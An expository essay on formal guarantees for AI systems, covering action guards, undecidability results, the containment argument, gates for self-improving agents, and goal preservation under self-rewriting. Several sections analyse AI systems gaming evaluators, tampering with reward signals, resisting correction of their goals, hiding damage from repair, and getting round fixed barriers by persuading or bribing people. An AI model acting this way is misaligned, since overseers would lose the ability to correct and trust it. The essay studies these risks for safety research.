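People who ask for a guarantee about an AI system may want one about its code, its acts, its goal or the outcome in the world. In the payment example, "the guard's code approves a payment only if 0 ≤ a ≤ b" is a claim about code, which we could prove from the program text. "The system never makes a payment that the recorded balance can't cover" is a claim about acts. It follows from the claim about code if the processor runs the code correctly and no payment bypasses the guard.

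"The planner is trying to pay the user's bills" is a claim about the planner's goal. The proof can't establish whether this is true, because we designed the proof to work for planners with any goal. "The user has electricity and no debts" is a claim about the outcome, which also depends on the bank, the electricity company and everyone else involved.

Several papers on guards for language-model agents acknowledge that restricting an agent's actions does not guarantee their outcomes. *Agentao* (2026) presents software that restricts which tools an agent may use and asks for confirmation of risky actions. The paper states that these rules do not formally prove safety and that the software can't fully determine what every external tool will do. *Position* (2026) describes a similar limit of control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system within a safe set of states. The set is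 invariant only under certain assumptions about the system's surroundings, and the guarantee weakens if those assumptions fail while the system is running.

Even a rule about acts may depend on something that a program can't check exactly. Ray compares the cap on transfers with a rule against emailing personal information to people who aren't on an approved list. A program can check the cap with addition and a comparison, but to check the email rule it needs a classifier that detects personal information, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. We could still prove that the guard blocks every email the classifier flags, but this is a weaker guarantee than the user wanted. Even an exact specification can fail to express what its author intended, as we discuss in a later section.

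### The objection that a guarded system may be useless

A guard that refuses every payment also keeps the balance from falling below zero. Schneider recognised that, in general, enforcing a stricter rule than necessary still prevents every violation of the original rule but may also forbid harmless behaviour, and that the strictest rule permits nothing.

Our payment guard isn't like this, because it makes every non-negative payment the balance can cover. Ray calls a guard *transparent* if it never blocks or alters the actions of an agent that is obeying the rule. He proves that a transparent guard can prevent every violation if and only if the rule is a safety property and the guard can work out, before each action takes effect, whether that action would break the rule. A guard can therefore enforce rules such as spending caps without making the agent less useful.

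When the guard relies on a fallible classifier, a stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows how to choose a threshold that gives a statistical guarantee on missed violations, but in some cases the only way to meet the guarantee is to block everything. The agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else, so error rates measured without a guard may not apply once the guard is in place. The proof about the payment guard still holds in that case because it covers every possible series of proposals.

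Some evidence suggests that agents can follow strict rules and still do useful work. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents AGENT-C, which restricts what a language model can generate so that its actions follow rules about their order. The paper reports that agents followed the rules in every case on several benchmarks, and did their tasks at least as well as agents with other guards. This comparison doesn't measure how much performance they lost relative to agents with no guard, and the rules covered only what someone had thought to specify.

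A transparent guard also can't make a bad planner useful. Ours would let the planner leave every bill unpaid, or send the whole £100 to a fraudster in a single payment. Adding a list of approved payees to the guard's specification would stop the fraud, but it would also block payment of the first bill from a new electricity company.

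## What no general checker can decide, and what restricted checkers can

An ideal gate for the payment system would read the code of any proposed guard, always finish, and correctly determine whether the guard meets its specification. A short proof, known since the middle of the twentieth century, shows that nobody can build such a gate. The proof applies to almost any question about what programs do, which has led some writers to conclude that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of a very capable AI.

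### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program can confirm that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm finishes with the right answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the halting problem is undecidable.

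Suppose a program H always finishes and correctly determines whether any program halts on any input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program A and uses H to check whether A halts when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that it halts, and halts if H outputs that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

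The gate for payment guards fails for a related reason. Given a program A and an input x, we can write a guard that runs A on x and then approves every payment. This guard will approve any overdraft the planner requests if A halts, but will never approve anything if A runs forever. A gate that could always determine whether a guard might approve an overdraft would therefore solve the halting problem.

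Henry Rice showed that the same trick works for every property that meets two conditions. The property must be *semantic*, meaning that it depends only on which output the program gives for each input, if any, and not on how its text achieves this. It must also be *non-trivial*, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. *Rice's theorem* is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. Let P be such a property:

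1. Assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks P. (If it has P, use "not P" instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.)
2. Because P is non-trivial, some program B has it.
3. Given any program A and input x, write a program T that takes an input y, runs A on x, and then runs B on y.
4. If A halts on x, T gives the same outputs as B, so it has P. If A doesn't halt on x, T runs forever on every input, so it lacks P.
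5. An algorithm that decided whether T has P would therefore decide whether A halts on x, which is impossible.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether every payment instruction comes straight after a comparison with the balance. It also doesn't cover questions with a time limit. We can find out whether a program halts within a thousand steps by running it for that many steps.

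The theorem still matters in practice for real computers, even though their memory is finite. A closed machine with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, we could run it that long to find out whether it halts, but a machine with just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

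Undecidability is a property of families of questions. Whether one program halts on one input has a right answer, and either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives it. This makes it hard to use the undecidability of the halting problem to draw conclusions about a particular AI system. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for example, appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem to conclude that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. To apply the halting problem to one system, such an argument must explain why a guarantee about that system would require answering the whole family of questions.

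### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues try to supply that reason. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether a program R will harm humans when it runs on data D, and a control function that lets R run if and only if it won't. They then describe HaltHarm, a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and afterwards executes an instruction that harms humans. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem.

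This shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it will cause harm. To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program it receives as data. They also assume that the state of the world could give it any such program as input, and that its language contains an instruction that harms humans. A checker for this one machine would then have to work for every program the machine might run. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that we can at best make the error rate as small as we like, but never zero.

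*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would be a universal machine, because engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what they calculate.

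The payment guard suggests another answer, which works even if the assumption is true, because the guard can refuse an overdraft without having predicted it. Similarly, the harm in HaltHarm comes from a single explicit instruction, so a guard could prevent it by refusing to execute that instruction. The control function that Alfonseca and colleagues prove impossible has a harder task, because it must determine in advance whether a whole run is harmful and must allow every harmless run.

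A guard would struggle to recognise every step that "harms humans", but the reason is the difficulty with specifications described in the last section, not the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the class of programs but rejected the idea. They think formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and an unrestricted programming language to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their claim about verification seems too strong. The verified C compiler from the first section takes other people's programs as input, and its proof covers programs written after the compiler was finished. But they are right that nobody has verified anything close to a system that takes the whole world as its input.

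Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, and restricted checkers have since helped settle the five-state case. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes the most symbols of any machine with the same number of states that eventually halts. When they wrote, nobody knew for certain which five-state machine held the record, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. According to *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025), settling the matter meant finding out whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognises a particular kind of endless behaviour and returns "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". In July 2024 they completed a machine-checked proof that a five-state machine still running after 47,176,870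 steps will never stop.

A decider that can answer "unknown" doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem, and any machine it leaves undecided can be passed to the next decider. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) lists the sequence of deciders that the proof used. Some machines needed settings that the collaborators chose for them individually. No fixed set of deciders will work for machines of every size. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, an algorithm that decides halting for all machines with a given number of states has to become more complex without limit as that number grows.

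### Building from parts that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can verify every possible AI model. They propose building systems from a finite set of components already proved to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, however large it is. The argument has the same form as an inductive invariant, but the induction is over steps of construction rather than steps in time.

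The main example is the property of always halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a finite stack of layers always finishes after a fixed amount of work. Suppose we have a *judge*, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If every input is L bits long, we can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. This decides whether the network is acceptable, but for inputs of only 64 bits, the length of eight typed characters, it would take almost 600 years at a billion inputs a second.

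Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: running the judge whenever someone uses the network and replacing any output it rejects with a default it accepts. The payment guard already works like this, with "pay nothing" as the default. They acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

The guarantee can fail when someone turns the network into an agent. A language model may finish each answer after a limited number of steps, but an agent program can call it again and again, perhaps forever. If the judge only examines a final output, it may never receive one. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also propose giving the agent a utility function with a growing penalty for time:

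U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that keeps rising and eventually exceeds any possible reward. The penalty is a weaker safeguard than a counter outside the agent's control, because it only stops an agent that actually chooses its actions using this utility function. The counter stops the agent whatever it is trying to do.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true only if the system has finitely many possible inputs, as their neural network does. Take a program that receives a number n, runs some program A for n steps, and outputs 1 if A has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, and it always outputs 0 exactly when A never halts. Deciding whether it always outputs 0 would therefore again mean solving the halting problem. The designer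 has to limit the inputs as well as the running time. Even then, as Melo and colleagues stress, the check may show that the system lacks the desired property.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies computability theory to self-modification. In its model, an agent p proposes a successor q, and a gate V either accepts q (V(p, q) = 1) or rejects it (V(p, q) = 0). The gate might be a set of tests, an automated code reviewer, or a reward model, which is a network trained to score outputs. Whatever its form, the gate must always finish running. A true score J measures how good each agent is, and q is a real improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

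Their first theorem is that no gate that always halts is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let J(p) be 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and let it be 0 otherwise. Take a current agent p that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and let the candidate q do the following on input 0:

- Run the gate on the pair (p, q).
- If the gate accepts, output 0.
- If the gate rejects, output 1.

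This program, q, has to refer to its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs can be written. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is incomplete.

The proof works only if the gate halts. If the gate ran forever on q, q would also run forever and score 0, so not accepting it would be correct. For an agent p that we know scores 0, a gate with no time limit could run each candidate and accept it if it outputs 1.

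Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's, because once we fix p, being better than p is a non-trivial semantic property of q. Their proof also provides a specific candidate that defeats the gate, which they see as a formal counterpart of AI systems that learn to satisfy an evaluator without doing the task well. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and ranks at least one program above another, so a perfect definition of "better" wouldn't help.

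A sound gate will reject q, but it loses only one strange improvement, and a one-line program that outputs 1 would score just as well. The danger is greater with a gate that leans towards accepting candidates, especially if whoever proposes them can predict its decisions.

### Looking for just one improvement

Moser and colleagues' second theorem concerns a gate that doesn't have to judge every candidate, only to return one real improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any. No always-halting procedure can do this for every list, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the proposals.

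Again, let p score 0. The generator's first proposal is a program q, and all its later proposals are copies of p. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it does anything else. If the searcher picks q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p. If the searcher reports that there is no improvement, it has missed q, which then scores 1. If it picks a copy of p, that program is no better than p.

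The searcher must choose from the list it receives. Without this rule, it could ignore the proposals and return the one-line program that outputs 1. So the theorem concerns an automated reviewer that depends on someone else's proposals, and doesn't show that improvements are hard to find by other means.

Letting a gate decide randomly doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and is wrong with a probability of at most one third on every pair. It has only finitely many possible sequences of tosses for each pair, so another program can work through them all, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out. By the same reasoning, the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues hope for can only be a small share of programs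 judged wrongly, not a small chance of error on every program.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct the program that defeats it. But that program still exists, so the gate is not both sound and complete for all candidates. A proposer can also learn about a secret gate from its past decisions. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, since a human isn't an algorithm that always halts. Such a gate could therefore be sound and complete as far as the theorems go, but they give no reason to expect that the human will judge correctly.

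### What time limits restore

The third theorem is a positive result for searches with fixed limits on the number of proposals, the time for generating each one, and the time T for testing each agent. It replaces the true score with a bounded score, which counts an output only if it arrives within T steps. A searcher can then run the current agent and every proposal up to these limits, and return the first proposal with a higher bounded score. It always halts, returns only proposals that raise the bounded score, and finds one whenever one exists within the limits.

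The candidate from the earlier proofs no longer works, because it has to run the searcher. The searcher runs candidates for up to T steps each, so it takes more than T steps in total, and the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that interact with their surroundings. Their result requires finitely many actions, observations and steps, a limit on computation per step, and rewards and probabilities that a computer can calculate as exact fractions. The searcher then calculates an agent's average reward by following every possible history. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there may be 10^20 histories, so this is mostly a result about what is possible in principle.

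The guarantee covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues show with an example that an agent can pass the gate again and again while its true score falls. Suppose there are six tasks, and the true score counts every task the agent eventually solves, however long it takes. The first agent solves all six but takes longer than the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast on one more task, at the cost of failing another completely:

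| Agent | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because the measured score rises each time. None of these agents refers to its own code or tries to deceive the gate. The slow solutions are lost because the gate doesn't measure them and so can't detect when they disappear.

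How bad this is depends on the tasks. If a late answer is useless, as it might be when a car has to brake, the measured score is closer to what we want than the "true" one, and the updates are real improvements. If the tasks are proofs of open problems, the last agent is much worse than the first. The decline in this example is limited, because every task solved in time counts towards both scores, so the true score can never be lower than the measured score. Once both are 3, any update that the gate accepts must bring the true score to at least 4. A measure that gives credit for wrong answers sets no such lower limit on the true score.

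Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit. In this example, a limit about twice as long would reveal the slow solutions and show that the first update was a mistake. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### Why a gate that checks proofs must miss improvements

We can easily make a gate sound by having it reject every proposal, or complete by having it accept every proposal. A more useful gate requires each proposal to come with a proof that it is an improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The gate then only has to check the proof, which always takes a finite time, and it is sound if the proof system is sound.

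Such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. To see why, let q be the one-line program that outputs 1, and let p be any agent at all. Replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when p scores 0, which includes the case where p runs forever. Suppose that every real improvement had a proof. We could then find out the score of any agent p by doing two things side by side:

- Run p and see whether it outputs 1.
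- Go through all possible proofs, one by one, and look for a proof that q is better than p.

One of the two would eventually succeed, so we would have an algorithm that decides, for any agent, whether it scores 1. Rice's theorem rules this out, so some real improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were finitely many, we could add them to the algorithm as a list of exceptions and it would work.

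In this example, the missing proofs all concern the old agent. If we already know that p scores 0, whenever a candidate outputs 1, a record of its run proves that it is better. For the payment guards, the missing proofs concern the new program. If a guard is unsafe, running it on some input will show this after finitely many steps, but a safe guard may be safe for a reason that the proof system can't establish. By the same argument, a gate that requires proofs will reject infinitely many safe guards.

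### Choosing a program that comes with a proof

All these impossibility results concern procedures that have to work for every program, and a designer doesn't need such a procedure. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out in a footnote to their 2013 paper on self-modifying AI that the designer only has to choose a program that comes with a proof. If she can't tell whether a program is safe, she can discard it and write another, as chip designers do with circuits. The CSER response makes much the same point about engineers and particular programs.

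This is a good answer to the claim that computability theory makes safe AI impossible. The improvements that a proof-checking gate misses may also not matter much, because many programs compute the same function, and the gate can accept a clearly written one in place of an obscure one.

However, the replacement isn't always available. For any sound proof system, we can list all the programs that can be proved in that system to halt on every input. We can then define a function whose value at n is one more than the nth program's output on input n. A computer can calculate this function for every n, but it differs from the nth program on input n, so no program on the list computes it. Any program that does compute it therefore has no proof, in that system, that it always halts. A designer who insists on such proofs gives up some functions completely, not just some ways of writing them. This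 function is artificial, and it isn't clear that any useful system would need one like it.

A more practical problem is that we don't know whether anyone can find a highly capable system that comes with a useful proof. People wrote the verified kernel and compiler with verification in mind, whereas training produces a neural network without any argument about how it will behave. Melo and colleagues want researchers to design architectures with guarantees before training them, but their paper contains no experiments and leaves the application to language models for future work. CSER also cautions that a system may be too complex to predict in practice, even though no theorem rules out predicting it. We can't infer from Rice's theorem how hard it will be to find a provable system.

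Self-improvement makes the search harder because the search has to succeed more than once. The original designer chooses a program and proves something about it, but the system then has to find a successor with a proof, and each successor must do the same. A system that can't find one can stay as it is, which is safe but ends the improvement. It can also accept weaker evidence, such as a test with a time limit, but then it may lose abilities that the test doesn't measure.

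Even an agent that finds a proof each time needs some further reason to believe that what its successor proves will be true, if the successor will also act on proofs. This problem remains even when the agent designs the successor, because it comes from Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own proofs.

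## When an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goal

Our payment guard had to work for a planner with any goal, even emptying the account. But a planner whose goal is to pay the user's bills might reject harmful changes to that goal without any guard. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals this way. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

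### Why an agent would turn down a new goal

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. An arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. After the change, the agent would rate every fire highly. But it refuses, because it has to decide while it still loves books, and a future spent burning them is terrible by its present goal.

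The argument has five premises:

1. The agent has a utility function and takes the action with the highest expected utility.
2. It can foresee, at least roughly, how a different utility function would change its later behaviour.
3. It uses its present utility function to score that later behaviour.
4. Its utility function is about the world, not about which utility function it has.
5. By its present utility function, a future self with the new goal would do worse than one with the old goal.

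Omohundro defends the first premise with a standard argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money driving in circles without being better off. An agent that inspects its own code has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and the expected utility theorem implies that an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. Omohundro expects the agent to write this function out explicitly so that its future versions have a record of its goal.

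Real systems may not have one clearly defined goal. *Fully Autonomous AI*, a computer science commentary, discusses the difference between goals in a more abstract sense and the fixed, measurable quantity that people often treat as an AI system's goal. If a system's behaviour comes from many competing habits, it may have no single function for judging a proposed change. If so, we can't use Omohundro's argument to predict what it will do.

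Omohundro also lists three kinds of agent that would want to change their utility function. One gets utility for as long as its stored utility function is zero, which violates the fourth premise. Another is short of memory and deletes parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use.

The third case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, violates the fifth premise. Suppose a rival can steal £100 from an agent that cares only about money, and taking revenge would cost the agent another £20. The agent would not take revenge, so the rival can steal safely. If the agent rewrites itself to value revenge and shows the rival its new code, the rival will not steal the £100. The agent therefore serves its present goal by adopting a different one. Omohundro considers all three cases odd, but the third could be common among agents that can read one another's code.

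### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems, which show how much the argument depends on its second and third premises. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any rewrite at any time. Real agents have fewer opportunities, but an agent that refuses harmful rewrites when all of them are available will also refuse when only a few are.

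They compare three agents, which calculate the value Q of an action in different ways:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′ + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u + γV(π′)]

Here u and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ are the ones it will have after the action. V is the value of all later steps, calculated by the same rule, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

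Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets utility for winning. The interface has a bug, and by typing a certain command the agent can replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. To put numbers on this, suppose the agent has ten games left, counts them equally, and wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries. After the change it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and we can suppose it would lose every game. It has two possible actions, to keep its utility function or to switch:

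| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice | Games it then wins, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switch | 0 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 0 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keep | 6 |

The hedonistic agent adds up the scores it will give its games when it plays them. After the switch it will give every game a 1, so switching is worth 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that replacing the utility function with a constant 1 is always optimal for such an agent. They worry that the agent might then care only about surviving to collect its scores, which could make it hard to stop, though it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

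The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, whatever it types. Both options look equally good to it, so it may switch by accident. It may also damage its own circuits, because it doesn't realise that this would affect its play. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself will typically build this kind of agent.

The realistic agent foresees that it would lose every game after the switch, and it counts those losses by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly tautological that such an agent does well by its original utility function, since that is what it maximises. Their theorem adds that every policy it ever installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction:

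1. The first policy acts optimally by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy at some step acts optimally, and it is considering a successor that would act worse than the first policy after some possible observation.
3. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so choosing this successor would lower its expected utility.
4. An optimal policy doesn't make such a choice, so it only installs successors that act optimally too.

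The property that the current policy is optimal under the original utility function is therefore an inductive invariant, meaning that each rewrite preserves it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that chooses the same actions. An earlier theorem by Hibbard showed only that at least one of the agent's optimal policies never modifies itself, so others might. That theorem holds even for ignorant agents.

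The invariant covers only situations the agent can reach through its own choices, so a successor might play terribly in positions it would never enter. If a hardware fault made it play a move it hadn't chosen, the theorem would no longer apply to what it did next.

### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how each action will change it, and they describe studying agents that have to learn this as an important next step. They also assume that the agent starts with an optimal policy, which leaves it little need to improve itself. A real agent improves itself because it isn't optimal, and by Vinge's principle it can't work out everything that a more capable successor would do. It would have to estimate V(π′), and the theorem doesn't limit the damage if the estimate is wrong.

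The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. The realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but if that function rewards the message "you won", the agent may alter the chess program to always send this message. Omohundro's example is a robot whose utility is its own count of wins, which it can increase directly, much like the reward channel in the first section. He thinks the problem disappears if the utility function refers to what we want to happen in the world, although writing such a function may be very difficult.

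The agent's original utility function also has to be the one its designers intended, because the realistic agent will preserve any mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent will also resist attempts to correct the mistake. If the designers planned for the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) makes the same point about values in general. Most values give an agent a reason to prevent further changes to them, but an agent with no values would have no reason to do anything, including learn.

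### Goals that change slowly

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, looks for a more flexible approach than fixing a goal permanently. He doubts that designers can protect a goal by making part of the system unchangeable, because the system will often find a way round that part by changing its other parts. It might also bribe or persuade someone to alter the fixed part. Omohundro also expects an agent to treat such barriers as problems to solve, for example by building another agent to do what it can't do itself.

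Goertzel proposes giving the system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. One version requires each change to be smaller than the last:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N))

G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, d measures the distance between two sets of goals, N is a length of time, and c is a number less than 1. If the first change has size 8 and c is ½, the next changes are smaller than 4, 2, 1 and so on, and all the changes, including the first, total less than 16. The goals eventually settle, but they may end up almost 16 units from where they began.

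Goertzel supports this with the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a rule F maps each point in a space to a point in the same space, and always shrinks the distance between two points by at least a fixed factor. Then applying F repeatedly moves every starting point toward the same point, which F leaves unchanged. Goertzel treats each point as a probability distribution over the AI system's possible states, and F as how that distribution changes over time. He argues that the metagoal makes F shrink distances on average, so the system will approach a stable pattern in which random events still cause small changes in its goals.

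This argument has a gap because the metagoal compares a system's goals with its own earlier goals, while the theorem requires two systems with different goals to become more alike. Two systems whose goals barely change both satisfy the metagoal, yet they stay about as far apart as they started. If F did bring all systems together, the final pattern wouldn't depend on the initial goals, so a system that started with a good goal would end up the same as one that started with a bad goal.

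For goals that keep changing at a moderate pace, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous rule mapping a compact, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. "Continuous" means that a small change in the system leads to a small change in what it becomes. "Convex" means that a blend of two workable versions of the system is also workable, and "compact" means roughly that every state the system will explore is close to one of a finite list of template states. The theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, so Goertzel has the system search for an approximate one, perhaps by simulating possible modifications of itself.

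In this version, the goals can move by at most a distance k in each period. That rules out sudden changes, but a thousand small changes in the same direction can still move the goals by 1,000k. A fixed point is a fixed probability distribution over goals, so the goal itself can still change. For example, a system could keep switching between two opposite goals while the distribution stays at a 50 per cent chance of each.

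Goertzel says he only sketches his proofs, and that he wants to push systems in a good direction rather than provide absolute guarantees. He lists several ways his argument could fail. The system might spend too little effort on the metagoal, rare events might change its goals drastically, the measure of distance might ignore something important, or later modifications might weaken the metagoal itself. The paper offers a research proposal and some mathematical analogies, but no theorem about an actual self-modifying system.

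### A million rewrites

An agent that wants to keep its goal can still change it by mistake. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goal, independently of all the others. The chance that the goal survives a million rewrites is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

To have a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goal through a million rewrites, the agent would need to cut the risk of losing it in each rewrite to about one in a hundred million. For a billion rewrites, the risk would have to be about one in a hundred billion, and nobody reaches either level of confidence by reading code carefully.

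Proofs could help because their errors would mostly come from the same source. If one checker verifies a million proofs from the same axioms, they are all correct as long as the axioms are true and the checker works. Suppose the chance of a fault in the axioms or the checker is one in a million, and nothing else can go wrong. The agent then keeps its goal through all million rewrites with probability 0.999999, because it takes that risk once instead of at every rewrite.

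Proofs aren't the only way to avoid independent errors. In a 2013 online debate about whether self-modifying AI needs proofs, one participant pointed out that the risk could shrink with each rewrite. If the risks were 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total would stay below 2 per cent forever. Another participant asked why they would shrink so quickly without a great deal of outside help. Some of the certificate schemes in a later section deliberately make the risks shrink by dividing a fixed error budget among all future rewrites.

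A critic of the proof-based approach suggested using *martingales*, a tool from probability theory. Suppose we could measure an agent's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose also that a rewrite sometimes lowers the agent's quality, but does not lower it on average. The chance that the quality is above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value at that time, which is at least its starting value. An agent that starts at 0.9 therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of never reaching 0, however many times it rewrites itself.

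Another participant replied that this mostly restates the problem, because it doesn't explain how to measure quality or keep the expected quality from falling. The critic thought even a restatement could be useful. It suggests, for example, that an agent should take a risk only if it expects what it learns to reduce its later risks by at least as much.

Mistakes can also be repaired. If people or other programs catch and fix 99 per cent of damaged goals before they do any harm, the risk per rewrite falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million, and the chance that the goal survives a million rewrites rises from 0.37 to 0.99. But Omohundro's argument also applies to a damaged agent, which judges the repair by its damaged goal and so has a reason to hide the damage or resist the repair. Repair is much more promising if the agent checks each successor before handing over control, because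 the agent still has its old goal then.

### The dispute over whether proof is needed

The critic in the 2013 debate also argued that researchers were treating self-modification as too separate a subject, because almost any kind of learning is self-modification and current AI algorithms change themselves all the time. Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition. In their model, an agent modifies itself only when it changes the rule that determines what it will do after any given history of observations. Q-learning, a standard method that updates an agent's estimates of how good each action is, doesn't count, because the rule stays the same even though the agent's actions change as it learns.

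This is partly a matter of definition, but it affects how much we can infer from the success of ordinary learning. A chess program might update its estimates a million times without any proof and keep getting better. Its learning rule and the rules of chess stay the same throughout. If the program could also rewrite its learning rule and its definition of winning, a bad change could affect how it judged every later change. The ordinary program's success is therefore only weak evidence about a program that can rewrite everything.

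A defender of the proof-based approach considered a hypothetical computer simulation of a human brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, while keeping its values. The defender expected that it would either end up with very different values or stop early because it realised it couldn't be confident enough in so many changes. The defender knew of only one way for it to become confident enough, which was to formally verify most of the changes.

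The critic replied that humans manage to reason about their own and others' future behaviour without formal proofs, so another kind of reliable reasoning might be possible. The defender agreed that it might, but doubted that ordinary human reasoning is reliable enough for billions of rewrites. The defender also didn't expect AI researchers to find a safe alternative by accident. Neither had experimental evidence, and the defender conceded that nobody could yet write down a realistic AI system to test the question on.

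They disagreed less about whether proofs would be useful. The critic, who had worked on both AI and software verification, pointed out that an agent can choose changes that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide the states of the world into a finite number of groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another if some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. The diagram includes everything that could happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't. If no path in it leads to a bad group, the change is safe. The agent might reject some good changes because the diagram is too crude, but the critic didn't see this as a serious restriction.

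The defender answered that the research had started by requiring a proof for each change, and that rejecting some safe changes wasn't the problem. The first agent in a long series can check the details of the second, but not those of the millionth. It therefore has to argue that the second agent will approve only safe successors, because the second agent will require proofs and whatever those proofs establish will be true.

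## Why a proof system cannot vouch for a successor as strong as itself

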